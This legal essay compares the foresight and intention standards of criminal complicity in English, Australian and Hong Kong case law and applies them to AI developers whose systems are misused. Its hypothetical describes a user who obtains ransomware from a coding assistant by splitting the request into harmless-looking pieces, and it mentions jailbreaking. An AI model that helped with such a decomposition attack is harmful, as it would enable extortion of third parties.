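# Foresight or intention: which standard of criminal complicity should apply to AI developers whose systems are misused

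## How criminal law treats those who help others commit crimes

Complicity is the part of criminal law that determines when a person who helps with or encourages a crime is guilty of it alongside the person who carries it out. For more than thirty years, English judges and academics disagreed about whether the helper must have intended to help with the crime or whether, at least in some cases, it was enough that the helper foresaw it. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court ruled in a murder case that intention is required.

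The same disagreement matters for AI developers, meaning companies (or people within them) that build an AI system and release it or run it for users. A developer may be quite sure that some users will commit crimes with its system, but may also dislike this and try to prevent it. Most of the cases that shaped complicity law involve knives, and no court appears to have applied either view to such a developer. Courts and legislatures could judge developers by what they foresaw or by what they intended. They could also create separate offences for people who supply tools, or leave the matter to civil law and regulation.

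### Principals and accessories

The principal is the person who actually commits the crime. An accessory, or secondary party, is someone who assists or encourages the principal. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court gave the example of a bank robbery in which one robber goes in with a shotgun, another keeps guard outside, and somebody else, who is nowhere near the bank, has provided the gun. The robber with the shotgun is the principal and the others are accessories, but all of them are guilty of robbery. English law has no lesser crime of "helping with a robbery" that automatically applies to the lookout.

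This can look harsh, but the court reasoned that an accessory shares in both the physical act and the blame because he assisted or encouraged the act, even though someone else carried it out.

Under section 8 of the Accessories and Abettors Act 1861, anyone who shall "aid, abet, counsel or procure" an indictable offence (roughly, one serious enough for a jury) is liable "to be tried, indicted and punished as a principal offender". A parallel provision covers minor offences. Apart from procuring, these verbs cover two kinds of conduct, assistance and encouragement. Parliament meant section 8 to simplify procedure and left the substance of accessory liability to judges, as before. Judges could therefore change the required state of mind in 1984, and change it back in 2016, without a new Act.

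To convict an accessory, the prosecution must prove a conduct element and a mental element. The conduct element is that the defendant assisted or encouraged the crime. The defendant need not have agreed with the principal to commit it. Being the principal's friend or standing nearby may be evidence of encouragement, since most people are bolder with supporters around them, but neither is enough by itself.

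The prosecution does not have to show that the help made any difference. The UK Supreme Court reasoned that where many people cheer on an attacker, nobody could prove that one particular voice mattered. Encouragement can count even if the principal ignores it and commits the crime anyway. *Secondary Liability*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, notes an exception for procuring a crime, which requires a causal link. The judges who made the general rule had accomplices and crowds in mind, but it seems to carry over to suppliers. If so, a supplier whose tool assisted a crime could not defend itself merely by showing that the criminal would have found another tool.

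But help can fade until it no longer makes someone an accomplice. In a case from 1672, three men rode out together to rob on the highway. One left the others at Hounslow and took a different road. The other two committed a robbery three miles away the same day, and the law did not treat the man who had left as their accomplice. Whether help has faded enough is a question of fact and degree.

### Crime A, crime B and the foresight rule

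The mental element, or *mens rea*, is the state of mind that the prosecution must prove. It is often clear. A man who drives a burglar to a house and keeps lookout, knowing what the burglar is there to do, plainly means to help with a burglary. Cases are harder when two people set out to commit crime A and one of them goes on to commit crime B. Suppose the burglar meets the householder and kills him. The driver helped with the burglary, but it is much less clear that he should be guilty of murder.

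In *Chan Wing-Siu v The Queen*, three men, each carrying a knife, had gone to a flat in Hong Kong, according to the prosecution to rob a man there. The man was stabbed to death and his wife was slashed across the head. In 1984 the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, a court in London that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries and then also heard them from Hong Kong, upheld the murder convictions and laid down the foresight rule. Under this rule, a person who takes part in crime A while foreseeing that a companion might commit crime B is guilty of crime B if the companion commits it, whether or not the person intended it. The judges were mainly concerned with armed ventures that escalate.

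The legal scholar Sir John Smith later named this doctrine parasitic accessory liability. Most people know it as "joint enterprise", which the UK Supreme Court said is not a legal term of art. Lawyers use the phrase loosely for several situations in which more than one person takes part in a crime, and some of the public took it to mean guilt by association.

### Jogee and Ruddock

Ameen Jogee and Mohammed Hirsi spent the evening of 9 June 2011 together, drinking, taking drugs and growing increasingly aggressive. Shortly before midnight they arrived at Naomi Reid's home in Leicester. The prosecution relied on her evidence for what followed. Jogee, angry about an encounter with another man, picked up a large kitchen knife, waved it about and talked of going to stab him. Reid wanted them to leave and told them she expected her partner, Paul Fyfe, home soon. They said they were not scared of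 him. After they left, Hirsi came back alone, and Jogee came and took him away. Reid texted Jogee not to bring Hirsi to the house again, but both men returned within minutes.

This time Hirsi took a knife from the kitchen and faced Fyfe in the hallway. Jogee was outside, hitting a car with a bottle and shouting at Hirsi to do something to Fyfe. At one point Jogee came to the doorway and leaned past Hirsi with the bottle raised, saying he wanted to smash it over Fyfe's head, but he was too far away to reach him. Hirsi stabbed Fyfe in the chest, and Fyfe died.

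Murder in English law requires an intention to kill or to cause really serious injury, and the jury had to be sure that Hirsi had such an intention. The requirement for Jogee was lower. The trial judge, correctly applying the foresight rule, told the jury to convict Jogee of murder if he had urged Hirsi on in the attack and had "realised" while doing so that Hirsi might stab Fyfe, intending to cause him really serious harm. The jury convicted both men in March 2012 without having to decide whether Jogee meant Hirsi to stab anyone.

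The Supreme Court heard Jogee's appeal together with one from Jamaica, for which the same judges sat as the Privy Council. Pete Robinson, a taxi driver, had been found dead on a beach in 2007 with his hands and feet tied and his throat cut. The prosecution said that two men, Hudson and Ruddock, had killed him while robbing him of his car. Hudson pleaded guilty to murder. A police officer testified that Ruddock had admitted tying Robinson up but said that Hudson used the knife. Ruddock told the court he had not been there and that the police had beaten him and offered him a bribe to help build a case against Hudson.

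Ruddock's case fits the pattern of crime A and crime B better than Jogee's does. A man who ties up a driver may intend only a robbery. But the trial judge told the jury that a defendant shared the other man's intention if he "knew that there was a real possibility" that the other man might have it and took part anyway. The judge also failed to tell them that someone could be a party to the robbery without being a party to the murder, and the jury convicted Ruddock.

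On 18 February 2016 the judges held unanimously that the Privy Council had got the law wrong in *Chan Wing-Siu*, partly because it had misread the older cases. They restored the intention rule, under which an accessory is guilty of a crime only if he intended to assist or encourage the principal to commit it. Foresight of the crime is only evidence of that intention.

The accessory must also intend to help the principal act with whatever state of mind the crime requires. The court gave the example of someone who encourages another person to take a bicycle without permission and return it. If the taker keeps the bicycle, he is guilty of theft, but the person who encouraged him is guilty only of the lesser offence of unauthorised taking.

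A person can intend something without desiring it, and the intention can be conditional. Bank robbers may hope that nobody resists and still intend to shoot if somebody does. Foresight still matters as evidence of intention. A jury that is sure a defendant foresaw crime B and carried on regardless may infer that he intended to help with it. The intention rule leaves that inference to the jury, which may decline to draw it.

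Jogee's counsel argued that he could not properly have been convicted even of manslaughter, the lesser form of unlawful killing, but the judges called the argument hopeless. He had joined a violent confrontation that carried an obvious risk of some harm, and a man had died. They ordered a retrial, and in September 2016 a jury in Nottingham found him not guilty of murder but guilty of manslaughter. Wilson (2016), in *Update on Joint Enterprise*, reported that the trial judge took the verdict to mean that Jogee had intended Hirsi to attack Fyfe and cause him some injury, but not death or serious injury. Jogee received a 12-year sentence in place of his life term.

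Both the legal rule and the evidence changed between Jogee's two trials. According to The Justice Gap's *Ameen Jogee cleared of murder, sentenced to 12 years for manslaughter*, the main prosecution witness came to the retrial reluctantly. She refused to confirm her earlier statement that Jogee had waved a bottle and shouted, and she told the court that he had not egged Hirsi on. The second jury therefore applied a stricter rule to a weaker case, and nobody can say how much each contributed to the murder acquittal.

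The prosecution accepted that Ruddock's appeal had to succeed if the foresight rule was wrong. The judges asked for written submissions on what should then happen to him.

### The ladder of mental states

"Foresight" and "intention" are two points on a longer scale. The relevant standards, from hardest to easiest to prove, are purpose, foresight of a virtual certainty, knowledge, foresight of a possibility, and foreseeability, which is not a state of the defendant's mind.

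Purpose is the clear case of intention. According to the Judicial College's *Crown Court Compendium Part I* (2024), the official guidance for judges on directing juries, a person intends a result if he acts in order to bring it about. His motive does not matter, and neither does a small chance of success. A man who fires at a distant enemy intends to hit him even if he will probably miss.

Virtual certainty covers a person who did not want a result but knew that it was bound to follow. The leading case is *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), decided by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. A man had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to hurt the child seriously. The trial judge told the jury that they could find intention if the defendant must have realised that there was a "substantial risk"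 of serious injury, and they convicted him of murder. The House of Lords held that this standard was too low because it blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and it replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. Under *Woollin*, a jury may find that a defendant intended a result he did not desire only if the result was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and he realised that it was.

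Because the direction uses the word "may", it is not quite settled whether foresight of a virtual certainty is a kind of intention or just very strong evidence of it. Lord Steyn, who gave the main opinion, wrote that under the direction a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended one. The Judicial College is more cautious. In its worked example, a defendant pours paraffin through a letterbox, sets it alight, and says he only wanted to frighten the person inside. The jury first considers whether he was trying to kill or seriously injure. If it is not sure of that, it considers whether death or serious injury was virtually certain, and then whether he realised this. Even if it answers yes to both, it must still decide whether he intended the harm, and it can find that he did not.

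The bar is high in either case. Judges should not replace "virtual certainty" with "very high probability", and Lord Steyn accepted that the test might not cover a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the disposal team, since the terrorist may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain. *Woollin* concerned a principal rather than an accessory. In *Case Comment*, Davidson (2016) reports a concern of the criminal lawyers Karl Laird and David Ormerod that *Jogee* left unclear how much foresight a jury needs before it can infer an accessory's intention.

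Knowledge is somewhat hard to rank against other mental states because it usually concerns facts rather than results. For example, a person intends to make a gain but knows that the goods are stolen. In law, knowledge means a true belief, so suspicion does not count. An accessory must know the facts that make the principal's conduct criminal. The UK Supreme Court cited a 1950 case in which a builder sold a house for £250 more than the legal maximum and took the extra money in advance. Magistrates convicted two of the solicitors who handled the sale of aiding the offence, but a higher court quashed the convictions because the two had not known about the £250.

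Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, a jury may treat a defendant as knowing something if he "deliberately shut his eyes to the obvious", or if he didn't ask because he suspected the truth and did not want it confirmed. The Judicial College distinguishes this from carelessness. Someone who simply neglects to make the inquiries that a prudent person would make is not treated as knowing what those inquiries would have revealed.

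Foresight of a possibility is a lower standard still. The defendant realises that something might happen and goes ahead. In many offences this is the core of recklessness, which also requires that taking the risk was unreasonable in the circumstances the defendant knew about. The foresight rule of 1984 required awareness of the possibility but had no separate test of reasonableness. Presumably such a test seemed unnecessary, since the rule applied only to people who were already taking part in crime A.

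### Foresight and foreseeability

Foreseeability is the lowest standard of fault. It depends on what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have realised, regardless of what the defendant actually thought. English law briefly came close to adopting this standard for murder. In *DPP v Smith* (1961), a driver trying to avoid arrest drove off with a policeman clinging to his car, and the policeman died. The House of Lords held that the driver must be taken to have foreseen whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen. Critics attacked the decision, and Parliament reversed it in section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967. Juries must now decide what the defendant actually foresaw or intended. They may infer this from what was likely to happen, but they do not have to.

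The rule that *Jogee* overturned depended on what the accessory foresaw, not on what a sensible person would have foreseen. In case after case, the judges who applied it wrote of what the accessory "foresaw", "realised" or "contemplated". The judge at Jogee's first trial told the jury to convict if Jogee saw that the stabbing might happen. People often mistakenly call the rule a foreseeability test, which is understandable. Even the UK Supreme Court wrote "foreseeability" at one point when summarising an earlier opinion, though it seems to have meant foresight.

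Foreseeability does matter in homicide law for manslaughter, the offence of which Jogee was eventually convicted. Someone who helps with an unlawful act is guilty of manslaughter if death results and all sober and reasonable people would have realised that the act carried a risk of some harm, whether or not the helper realised it.

For companies, foreseen and foreseeable misuse differ greatly. A company that looks for possible misuses of its product before release and records what it finds has foreseen those misuses, while a company that never considered them has not, however obvious the danger.

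### One developer in three versions

A hypothetical case helps to compare the standards. A company runs an AI coding assistant that writes and repairs software on request. It has several million users, and nearly all of them use it for ordinary work. One user, the principal, gets it to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and uses the ransomware to extort money from a small firm. Only the company's role changes between versions of the case.

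In version 1, the company tests the assistant before release and finds that a patient user can obtain working ransomware by splitting the request into harmless-looking pieces. It concludes that some users will do this, though it cannot tell which. The company adds filters that stop most of the attempts its testers can devise, and releases the assistant. The filters miss the extortionist, and the company learns of the crime only afterwards.

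Version 2 starts with the same tests and filters. Some weeks after release, the company's staff learn that one account holder is using the assistant for extortion. The company keeps serving the account. Nobody there wants the extortion to succeed, and the company earns only the ordinary subscription fee. The attack on the small firm happens after the staff learn of the extortion.

In version 3, the company advertises to criminals on forums where extortionists buy and sell their tools, and promises not to ask what the code is for. The user who attacks the firm signed up through one of these advertisements.

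## The case for liability based on foresight

The 1984 rule covered only people who had already joined in crime A, and most of the arguments for it depend on that restriction. It was therefore narrower than a standard based on foresight alone, under which the company might seem guilty in all three versions, because in each it foresees that people will use its assistant for crime.

### From probable consequences to foresight

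Under the earliest form of the standard, an accessory could be liable for a crime he had not foreseen. In 1762 the English judge Sir Michael Foster described a man who advises another to commit a robbery. The robber kills the victim, perhaps because the victim resists or to conceal the crime. Foster thought the adviser was also guilty of murder, because the killing was a probable consequence of the robbery "in the ordinary course of things". But if the robber knowingly committed a quite different kind of felony from the one the adviser had urged, Foster thought the robber alone was guilty of it.

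Courts still disagree about what became of this test in the nineteenth century. The UK Supreme Court found that judges had replaced it with a requirement of shared purpose. In an 1831 case, two men took carts out at night to steal apples, and one beat the landowner's watchman with a bludgeon. The judge told the jury to acquit the other man if the two had planned only the theft. The High Court of Australia, in *Miller v The Queen* (2016), found the old cases harder to reconcile. Some judges had required a shared plan to use violence but others had not, and a leading textbook continued to include a version of Foster's test until 1958. The jurist Sir James Stephen put the test into a draft criminal code of 1879. Parliament never enacted the code, but Queensland borrowed from it, and the test is still law there and in Western Australia and Tasmania.

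During the twentieth century, common law courts gave more weight to what a defendant actually had in mind. Foster's test needed a subjective replacement, either intention or foresight. In *Chan Wing-Siu* the Privy Council chose foresight, but not very clearly, because Sir Robin Cooke's opinion treated "contemplation" of a crime and "authorisation" of it as the same idea. Sir John Smith pointed out in 1990 that a person can expect a companion to do something without agreeing to it. The English Court of Appeal accepted this and settled on foresight alone. The High Court of Australia did the same in 1995, and the House of Lords followed in 1997 in the joint appeals *R v Powell* and *R v English*.

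The new rule was harsher than the old one in one respect. Foster required the further crime to be probable, while the foresight rule required only that the defendant thought it possible. A robber who foresaw an unlikely killing might escape a murder conviction under Foster's test but be guilty under the foresight rule.

### What the prosecution had to prove

Taking part in crime A usually meant an agreement with the principal, which could be unspoken. Wong (2025) recounts Powell's case in *Does the Basic Joint Enterprise Principle Have Any Value?* Three men went to buy drugs, which was crime A, and one of them shot the dealer dead when he came to the door. The prosecution argued that even if the third man had fired, the other two were guilty of murder because they knew he had the gun and realised he might use it to kill.

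The defendants in *Chan Wing-Siu* argued that they could be liable only if they had thought crime B more likely than not. The Privy Council rejected this, but accepted that a risk would not count if the defendant had thought of it only fleetingly and had genuinely dismissed it as negligible. To be guilty of murder, a defendant had to realise that a companion might kill with the intention that murder requires, and carry on with crime A regardless.

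The defendant also had to foresee the kind of attack that caused the death. English, who was 15, and another youth attacked a police sergeant with wooden posts. The other youth then drew a knife and stabbed the sergeant to death. The House of Lords quashed English's murder conviction because he may not have known about the knife, and it considered a stabbing "fundamentally different" from the attack he had foreseen. Lord Hutton, who gave the main opinion, added that a defendant who foresaw a gun could not escape liability on this ground if the killer used a knife, since one is as dangerous as the other.

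Under the foresight rule, openly objecting to crime B would not protect the defendant. Smith imagined an accomplice who knows that the principal will use a weapon if he has to. The accomplice tells the principal that he does not agree to this, but goes along anyway. If the principal uses the weapon to kill, the accomplice is guilty of murder. The example matters for developers because their terms of use usually forbid crime.

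### Why judges defended the rule

The judges in *Powell and English* knew it was odd that the killer needed a murderous intention, while his companion could be guilty of the same murder merely because he foresaw that it might happen. Lord Steyn defended the rule on practical grounds. He thought that proof of a murderous intention would be "well nigh impossible" in most joint enterprise cases. He also said experience had shown that crimes committed in groups "only too readily escalate", and that the law needed an effective way to deal with those who join them. He cited no figures, and the UK Supreme Court later found no objective evidence that the law before 1984 had failed to protect the public.

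Lord Hutton also argued that an accomplice has time to reflect that the principal may lack. During a bank robbery, the man with the gun may suddenly meet a security guard and have to decide whether to shoot or face arrest. His accomplice is under no such pressure, and could have thought about the gun beforehand and decided not to come. On this view, the accomplice's lesser mental state does not make him much less blameworthy, because he formed it calmly.

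These arguments explain why the rule is useful, but they do not quite explain why foreseeing a murder should make somebody a murderer. Andrew Simester, a criminal law scholar, tried to explain this. As the High Court of Australia summarised his theory, an ordinary helper does wrong by contributing to another person's crime, while someone who joins a criminal venture commits a different wrong by setting out on a crime with others, aware that one of them may commit a further crime along the way. Unlike a shopkeeper who sold the robbers a torch, the lookout at a bank robbery has made the robbery his own project, and he takes on some responsibility for how his partners carry it out. If this is right, the lower mental threshold is less of an anomaly, because the lookout's guilt does not depend on the rules for ordinary helpers.

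Simester's theory gives a good reason to blame the lookout for more than the robbery, but it less clearly justifies a murder conviction. Lord Mustill joined the decision in *Powell and English* with evident unease and would have preferred a lesser form of guilt for people who had carried on without agreeing to the greater crime.

### Australia and Hong Kong keep the rule

Six months after *Jogee*, the High Court of Australia had to decide whether to follow it. Miller, Smith and Presley had spent much of a day in December 2012 drinking with Joshua Betts near Adelaide. After a quarrel in the street, the group went back there and Betts stabbed a man to death. The trial judge allowed the jury to convict the other three of murder under the foresight rule, and the jury found them guilty.

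Five of the seven judges kept the rule in a joint judgment. They thought the choice between foresight and intention was a question of policy, which the old cases did not settle. They stressed how hard it is to prove what each member of a group did, and noted that the prosecution often cannot identify the killer. They also used Smith's example of the accomplice who objects to the weapon. He could hardly be said to intend its use, even conditionally, but the judges thought him no less blameworthy than an accomplice who had agreed to it.

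The judges' other reasons concerned the proper role of a court. Lawyers for the three men had not identified any decided case in which the rule had caused injustice. Changing the rule would also affect the rest of complicity law and perhaps the definition of murder, so the judges preferred to leave that to parliaments. Victoria had already replaced its common law of complicity with a statute. The New South Wales Law Reform Commission had recommended requiring foresight of a probability in homicide cases, but the state's parliament had not acted. These reasons support keeping a settled rule more than adopting a new one.

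Justice Gageler dissented on this point. He described the problem as "one of over-criminalisation" and denied that the rule was deeply entrenched, in a passage quoted in the University of Melbourne's *Miller v The Queen; Smith v The Queen; Presley v DPP (SA)*.

The three men still won a further hearing, because the lower court had not properly considered how drunk they were. An expert had estimated Miller's blood alcohol at about 0.24 to 0.34 per cent at the time of the attack and testified that a person in that state might be unable to foresee the consequences of some decisions. If Miller did not in fact foresee a murderous attack, the foresight rule could not apply to him, however obvious the danger would have been to a sober man.

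Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal reached the same conclusion in *HKSAR v Chan Kam Shing* in December 2016. The decision was unanimous, as 2 Hare Court's *No Wrong Turn in Hong Kong* notes. Chan belonged to a triad (a criminal gang) whose boss had ordered a knife attack on members of a rival faction. Chan went looking for victims, but by the time he reached the scene, other gang members had fatally injured a man. The court accepted that it could have upheld his murder conviction under the ordinary rules for accessories, but it reviewed the foresight rule because *Jogee* had put that rule in doubt.

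Krebs (2017), in *Hong Kong Court of Final Appeal*, sets out and criticises the court's three reasons. The court said that people who join a criminal venture are "gravely culpable" for the further crimes they foresee. It considered the rule valuable in fast-moving situations where the evidence is uncertain. It also thought that *Jogee*'s alternative, conditional intention, would be hard to apply. If intention means either desire or foresight of a virtual certainty, the prosecution would have to prove that an armed robber wanted his partner to shoot if someone resisted, or was virtually certain that he would. That is a heavy burden, and the court suspected that English judges were already requiring less in practice. Krebs agrees that two English appeal decisions from 2016 came close to treating foresight as enough.

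Krebs is less persuaded by the argument about blame, which she calls "mere assertion". She argues that taking part in crime A while foreseeing crime B is not morally equivalent to taking part in crime B. She finds the court's other suggestion, that the participant tacitly authorises the further crime, much more convincing. But an accomplice who had objected to the weapon would be acquitted on this second argument and convicted on the first. The Hong Kong judges may also have misunderstood *Jogee*. Krebs and Wong both suggest that they took it to have abolished liability for crimes that the parties had actually agreed to commit, which it had not.

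Neither court appears to have reversed its position since, although Australia has narrowed the rule. The High Court of Australia's *Mitchell v The King* (2023) concerned a break-in to steal cannabis during which at least one of the burglars beat a man, who died. Under South Australian law, causing death by an intentional act of violence during certain serious crimes is murder, even without an intention to kill or seriously injure. The trial judge had combined this law with the foresight rule and told the jury that it was enough if a burglar had contemplated any intentional violence, even a blow to the back of the leg. The High Court quashed the convictions and ordered a new trial. Two days later, a New South Wales judge stopped the murder trial of five other people because of the ruling, according to The New Daily (2023). The judge read it as abolishing the combination of the two rules throughout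 Australia, but not the foresight rule itself.

A paper published by the Supreme Court of Victoria (2018) reported that the common law rule applied in Australia only in New South Wales and South Australia, and that most commentators thought *Jogee* correct. New South Wales had still not replaced the rule by statute in 2024, according to Bar News' *Limits of knowledge for joint criminal enterprise under Victorian statute* (2024). Hong Kong's top court remarked, without having to decide the point, that the rule might apply to people at a riot who foresee a more serious offence, according to the summary in Bernacchi Chambers' *HKSAR v Lo Kin Man* (2021).

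### Writers on AI

In 2010 the criminal law scholar Gabriel Hallevy proposed a test similar to Foster's for artificial intelligence. His "natural probable consequence" model applied to programmers and users who should have foreseen a crime that an AI system committed without anyone having planned it. A programmer who was merely careless would be guilty only of an offence for which negligence is enough. But if a programmer designed a robot to rob a bank and the robot killed somebody during the robbery, Hallevy would hold the programmer fully responsible for the killing. Even under this model, a programmer had to set out to commit one crime before becoming fully liable for another. The model also concerned crimes by machines, whereas in the coding assistant example the principal is a human extortionist.

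Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, applies the foresight rule to users of AI rather than developers. The paper is about AI agents that plan crimes and hire people through freelance websites to carry out the physical parts. Citing *Chan Wing-Siu*, Krook writes that if a user asks an agent to help with one crime and the agent then commits a larger one, the user's liability depends on whether the user foresaw the larger crime as a "possible" outcome of their joint enterprise.

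That had not been English law for ten years. Krook never mentions *Jogee*, although his earlier description of the intention requirement uses wording from it, taken from a parliamentary briefing. His use of the rule also conflicts with his own argument that an AI agent cannot have a guilty mind. The rule made a person an accessory to a companion's crime, and an agent that cannot have a guilty mind has not committed the larger crime in the sense the rule requires.

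Krook considers whether a developer could be negligent or reckless when a user "jailbreaks" its system by tricking it into ignoring its safeguards. He does not apply the possibility test to developers. Records of internal testing might show that the developer knew about certain crimes in advance. Krook thinks a developer that foresaw a cyberattack and put in no safety features could be negligent, while one with safeguards could say that it had not intended the crime. He concludes that a developer might be liable through criminal negligence.

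This confuses recklessness with negligence, and negligence does not require the developer to have been aware of the risk. English law also has no general crime of negligence. Among serious crimes, negligence applies mainly to manslaughter, so it would not help much with extortion. Krook sees the law's reluctance to punish people for failing to act as another obstacle. One exception involved a man in the passenger seat of a car who could have controlled the driver, but Krook points out that a developer is not in that position when a user types a request. That seems right for a model that people download and run on their own machines. It is less convincing for the coding assistant, because every request passes through the company's systems and the company can refuse it.

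Foresight is harder to attribute to a company than to a person, because a court must decide whose foresight counts as the company's. English law has traditionally looked to a few directors and senior managers. Krook prefers an Australian approach that looks for a company's state of mind in its systems and policies. Under that approach, a developer with no proper process for testing its product could count as reckless. He accepts that this would require new law, as would the strict liability offences he proposes for risks to society as a whole.

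### The strongest argument against developers

Neither Hallevy nor Krook argues that a developer should be guilty of a user's crime simply because it foresaw the crime. But the judges' reasons can be adapted to make that argument, and some of them apply better to a software company than to a man in a street fight.

Lord Hutton's point about time is the clearest example. A company can spend months deciding whether to release a system, and it can commission more tests or postpone the launch. The UK Supreme Court replied to Hutton partly by pointing to young people who get caught up in a sudden fight, but a developer's situation is hardly comparable. Sir Robin Cooke's warning in *Chan Wing-Siu* also applies. He did not want an armed robber to escape liability by relying on an earlier assessment of the risk that was "only too likely to have been optimistic". A company assessing its own product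 before a launch has obvious reasons to be optimistic too.

The company also knows more than most accomplices. A burglar's driver has to guess what the burglar might do if he meets the householder. The company in version 1 has paid testers to find out how to obtain ransomware from its assistant, and it knows that the method works. It also has more control. A driver can do little once the burglar is in the house, but a company that runs its own system can add filters, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, it gives up most of that control, which makes the decision to publish more serious.

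The company's financial gain gives some support for liability. It earns revenue from the release and may save money on safeguards, while the people whose files the extortionist locks bear much of the losses. However, criminals may provide only a tiny share of the company's income, so its profits suggest a motive for risking other people's safety rather than a stake in the extortion.

Lord Steyn's worry about proof also applies to AI developers. Hardly any developer will want its users to commit extortion, and those that do are unlikely to write it down. From the outside, a company that does not care whether its users are extortionists may look much like one that is trying hard to stop them. If the law requires a purpose to help, both companies will usually escape liability. Foresight is easier to prove because the test results are evidence of it.

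Some of the judges' reasons do not apply to AI developers. Steyn was thinking of groups whose violence escalates, and a company that sells subscriptions is not part of such a group. The High Court of Australia was worried about cases in which nobody can tell who struck the blow, but an online service's account records may show which user asked for what.

### The missing crime A

The main difficulty is that releasing a coding assistant is lawful. Cooke wrote of a "common unlawful enterprise", and Steyn of those who join others in "criminal enterprises". Simester's theory depends on people setting out on a crime together. In version 1, the company released a product and one of its millions of users committed extortion with it, so the company and the extortionist did not set out on a crime together.

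An Australian case from 1980, also called *Miller* but unrelated to the later one, came closer to this situation. The UK Supreme Court discussed it in *Jogee*. The defendant regularly drove another man out to pick up young women for sex. On seven of these outings the other man murdered the woman, and the defendant helped him dispose of the body. A jury convicted the defendant of every murder except the first. Going out to meet women for consensual sex is not a crime, so there was no crime A. The High Court of Australia approved the trial judge's direction because it took him to mean that the two men's plan included possible murder. The case therefore does not support the idea that lawful activity plus foresight is enough.

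Applying the rule to developers would extend it beyond anything its defenders upheld, and it would be difficult to limit the extension to developers. Kitchen shops know that some customers will stab people, and banks know that some accounts will receive the proceeds of fraud, but the original rule did not make them liable unless they had joined in a crime. Parliament could make it an offence to release an AI system without adequate testing, but that offence would not serve as the crime A that the original rule required, because the company would commit it without the extortionist.

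A court could reasonably answer this objection by replacing the requirement of crime A with a test of unreasonable risk. A developer would then be guilty of a user's crime if it foresaw the crime and went ahead when a reasonable company would not have done. Crime A made it unnecessary to ask whether the risk was worth taking, because nobody has a good excuse for robbing a bank. A company may also have no good excuse, for example if it knows that a cheap filter would block most attempts to write ransomware and leaves the filter out to save a week. The test would protect most kitchen shops, because their trade is useful and they can do little to prevent the occasional stabbing.

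The reply is a good one, but it changes the rule into a form of recklessness. It also overlooks Simester's reason for holding that the robber's accomplice shared responsibility for crime B, which was that he had joined forces with the person who committed it. A careless developer may never have heard of the extortionist. Its carelessness may deserve punishment, but that does not by itself show that it is guilty of extortion. Judges also have a reason not to extend the foresight rule to a new class of defendants. The Australian judges kept the rule partly because they thought that large changes to complicity law should come from parliaments, and that caution counts equally against extending it.

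### The three versions under the foresight rule

The table shows how the rule applies in its original form and in two extended forms. The simpler extension leaves out crime A and requires only that the company foresaw the extortion as a possibility and went ahead. The other also requires that going ahead was unreasonable. No court has adopted either extension.

| Version | Rule as it stood | Crime A dropped | Crime A replaced by unreasonable risk |
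|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Company releases with filters | Not guilty | Guilty | Probably not guilty |
| 2. Company keeps serving a known extortionist | Probably not guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| 3. Company advertises to criminals | Probably guilty, but foresight adds little | Guilty | Guilty |

In version 1, simply dropping crime A leads to a harsh result. The company is guilty because its testers found the danger, and every filter it adds is further evidence that it knew. A company that tested less might escape liability, unless it had been wilfully blind. The test of unreasonable risk is fairer. Nearly all the users do ordinary work and the filters stop most known attacks, so the company would probably be acquitted unless it had rejected an affordable safeguard that would have made a real difference.

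In version 2 the company knows who the extortionist is and could close the account. It seems to have no good reason to leave it open, so it would be guilty under either extension. It probably would not be guilty under the original rule, because selling somebody a subscription is not agreeing to commit extortion with him. The company might still be guilty as an ordinary accessory if knowingly supplying a criminal counts as intending to help him, but that would not depend on the foresight rule.

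In version 3 the company has offered its help to extortionists, and one of them has accepted. A jury could find at least an unspoken agreement to help with extortion, and the company's promise not to ask questions would make a plea of ignorance hard to believe. The company would then be guilty of the extortion because it meant to help, and foresight would matter only if the extortionist went further, for instance by attacking the firm's owner when the ransom did not arrive. Under the original rule, the company would also be guilty of that attack if it had realised that something like it might happen.

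## The case for requiring an intention to assist

In *Jogee* the UK Supreme Court rejected the foresight rule partly because of older cases and partly because of its view of what should make one person guilty of another's crime. Only the arguments about guilt matter much to a software company. The court also relied on manslaughter law to deal with people who lacked the necessary intention, which would seldom work for developers.

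### The misread cases

In *Chan Wing-Siu*, the Privy Council cited only two English cases, and the Supreme Court thought neither supported the foresight rule. One was about how a jury should treat a prosecution witness. In the other, a man's companion went completely beyond what the two had agreed, and the judges did not consider whether an accessory needs intention or only foresight.

When the House of Lords approved the rule in 1997, Lord Hutton relied heavily on a 1963 case. Four men got into a row in a pub. One of them, Wesley Smith, went outside with another and threw bricks at the building. A third, who had stayed inside, fatally stabbed the barman with a knife that Smith knew he carried. The jury acquitted Smith of murder but convicted him of manslaughter. Lord Hutton read the appeal judgment as support for convicting on foresight, but the appeal concerned only manslaughter. The trial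 judge had told the jury that only someone who intended serious harm was guilty of murder, and the appeal judges had praised his summing-up. Lord Hutton quoted part of the summing-up but stopped before the instruction on murder.

Not everyone accepts the court's account of the law's history. Dyson (2017), in *Ever working in practice, but never in theory?*, notes Findlay Stark's argument that similar rules existed before the 1980s. Stark thought the judges in *Jogee* were reforming the law, though they presented the decision as correcting a mistake. Sir Richard Buxton, a former appeal judge, called the decision an "upheaval". Dyson, who advised both appellants, disagrees with Stark but accepts that the history is debatable.

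If Stark is right, the judges overstated the support for their reading of the old cases, but their arguments about guilt, which are the ones that bear on developers, would still hold. The history matters to developers mainly because an English court that wanted to convict one on foresight alone would now find little precedent for it.

### Foresight as evidence

The court's central objection was that foresight is ordinarily just evidence from which a jury can infer intention, and *Chan Wing-Siu* had turned that evidence into a rule of law. The court thought intention was the proper subjective replacement for Foster's test. It added that Parliament had drawn the same distinction in the Serious Crime Act 2007, which makes it an offence to do something intended to assist a crime. Under that Act, a person does not intend to assist merely because the assistance was foreseeable.

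This reasoning applies well to developers, because companies with the same foresight can have very different attitudes. Suppose two companies receive identical test reports showing that a patient user can get a coding assistant to write ransomware. One builds filters, as in version 1. The other uses the report to decide which features to advertise to extortionists, as in version 3. If foresight automatically counted as intention, the two companies would be equally guilty, but a jury that treats the report as evidence of intention can distinguish between them.

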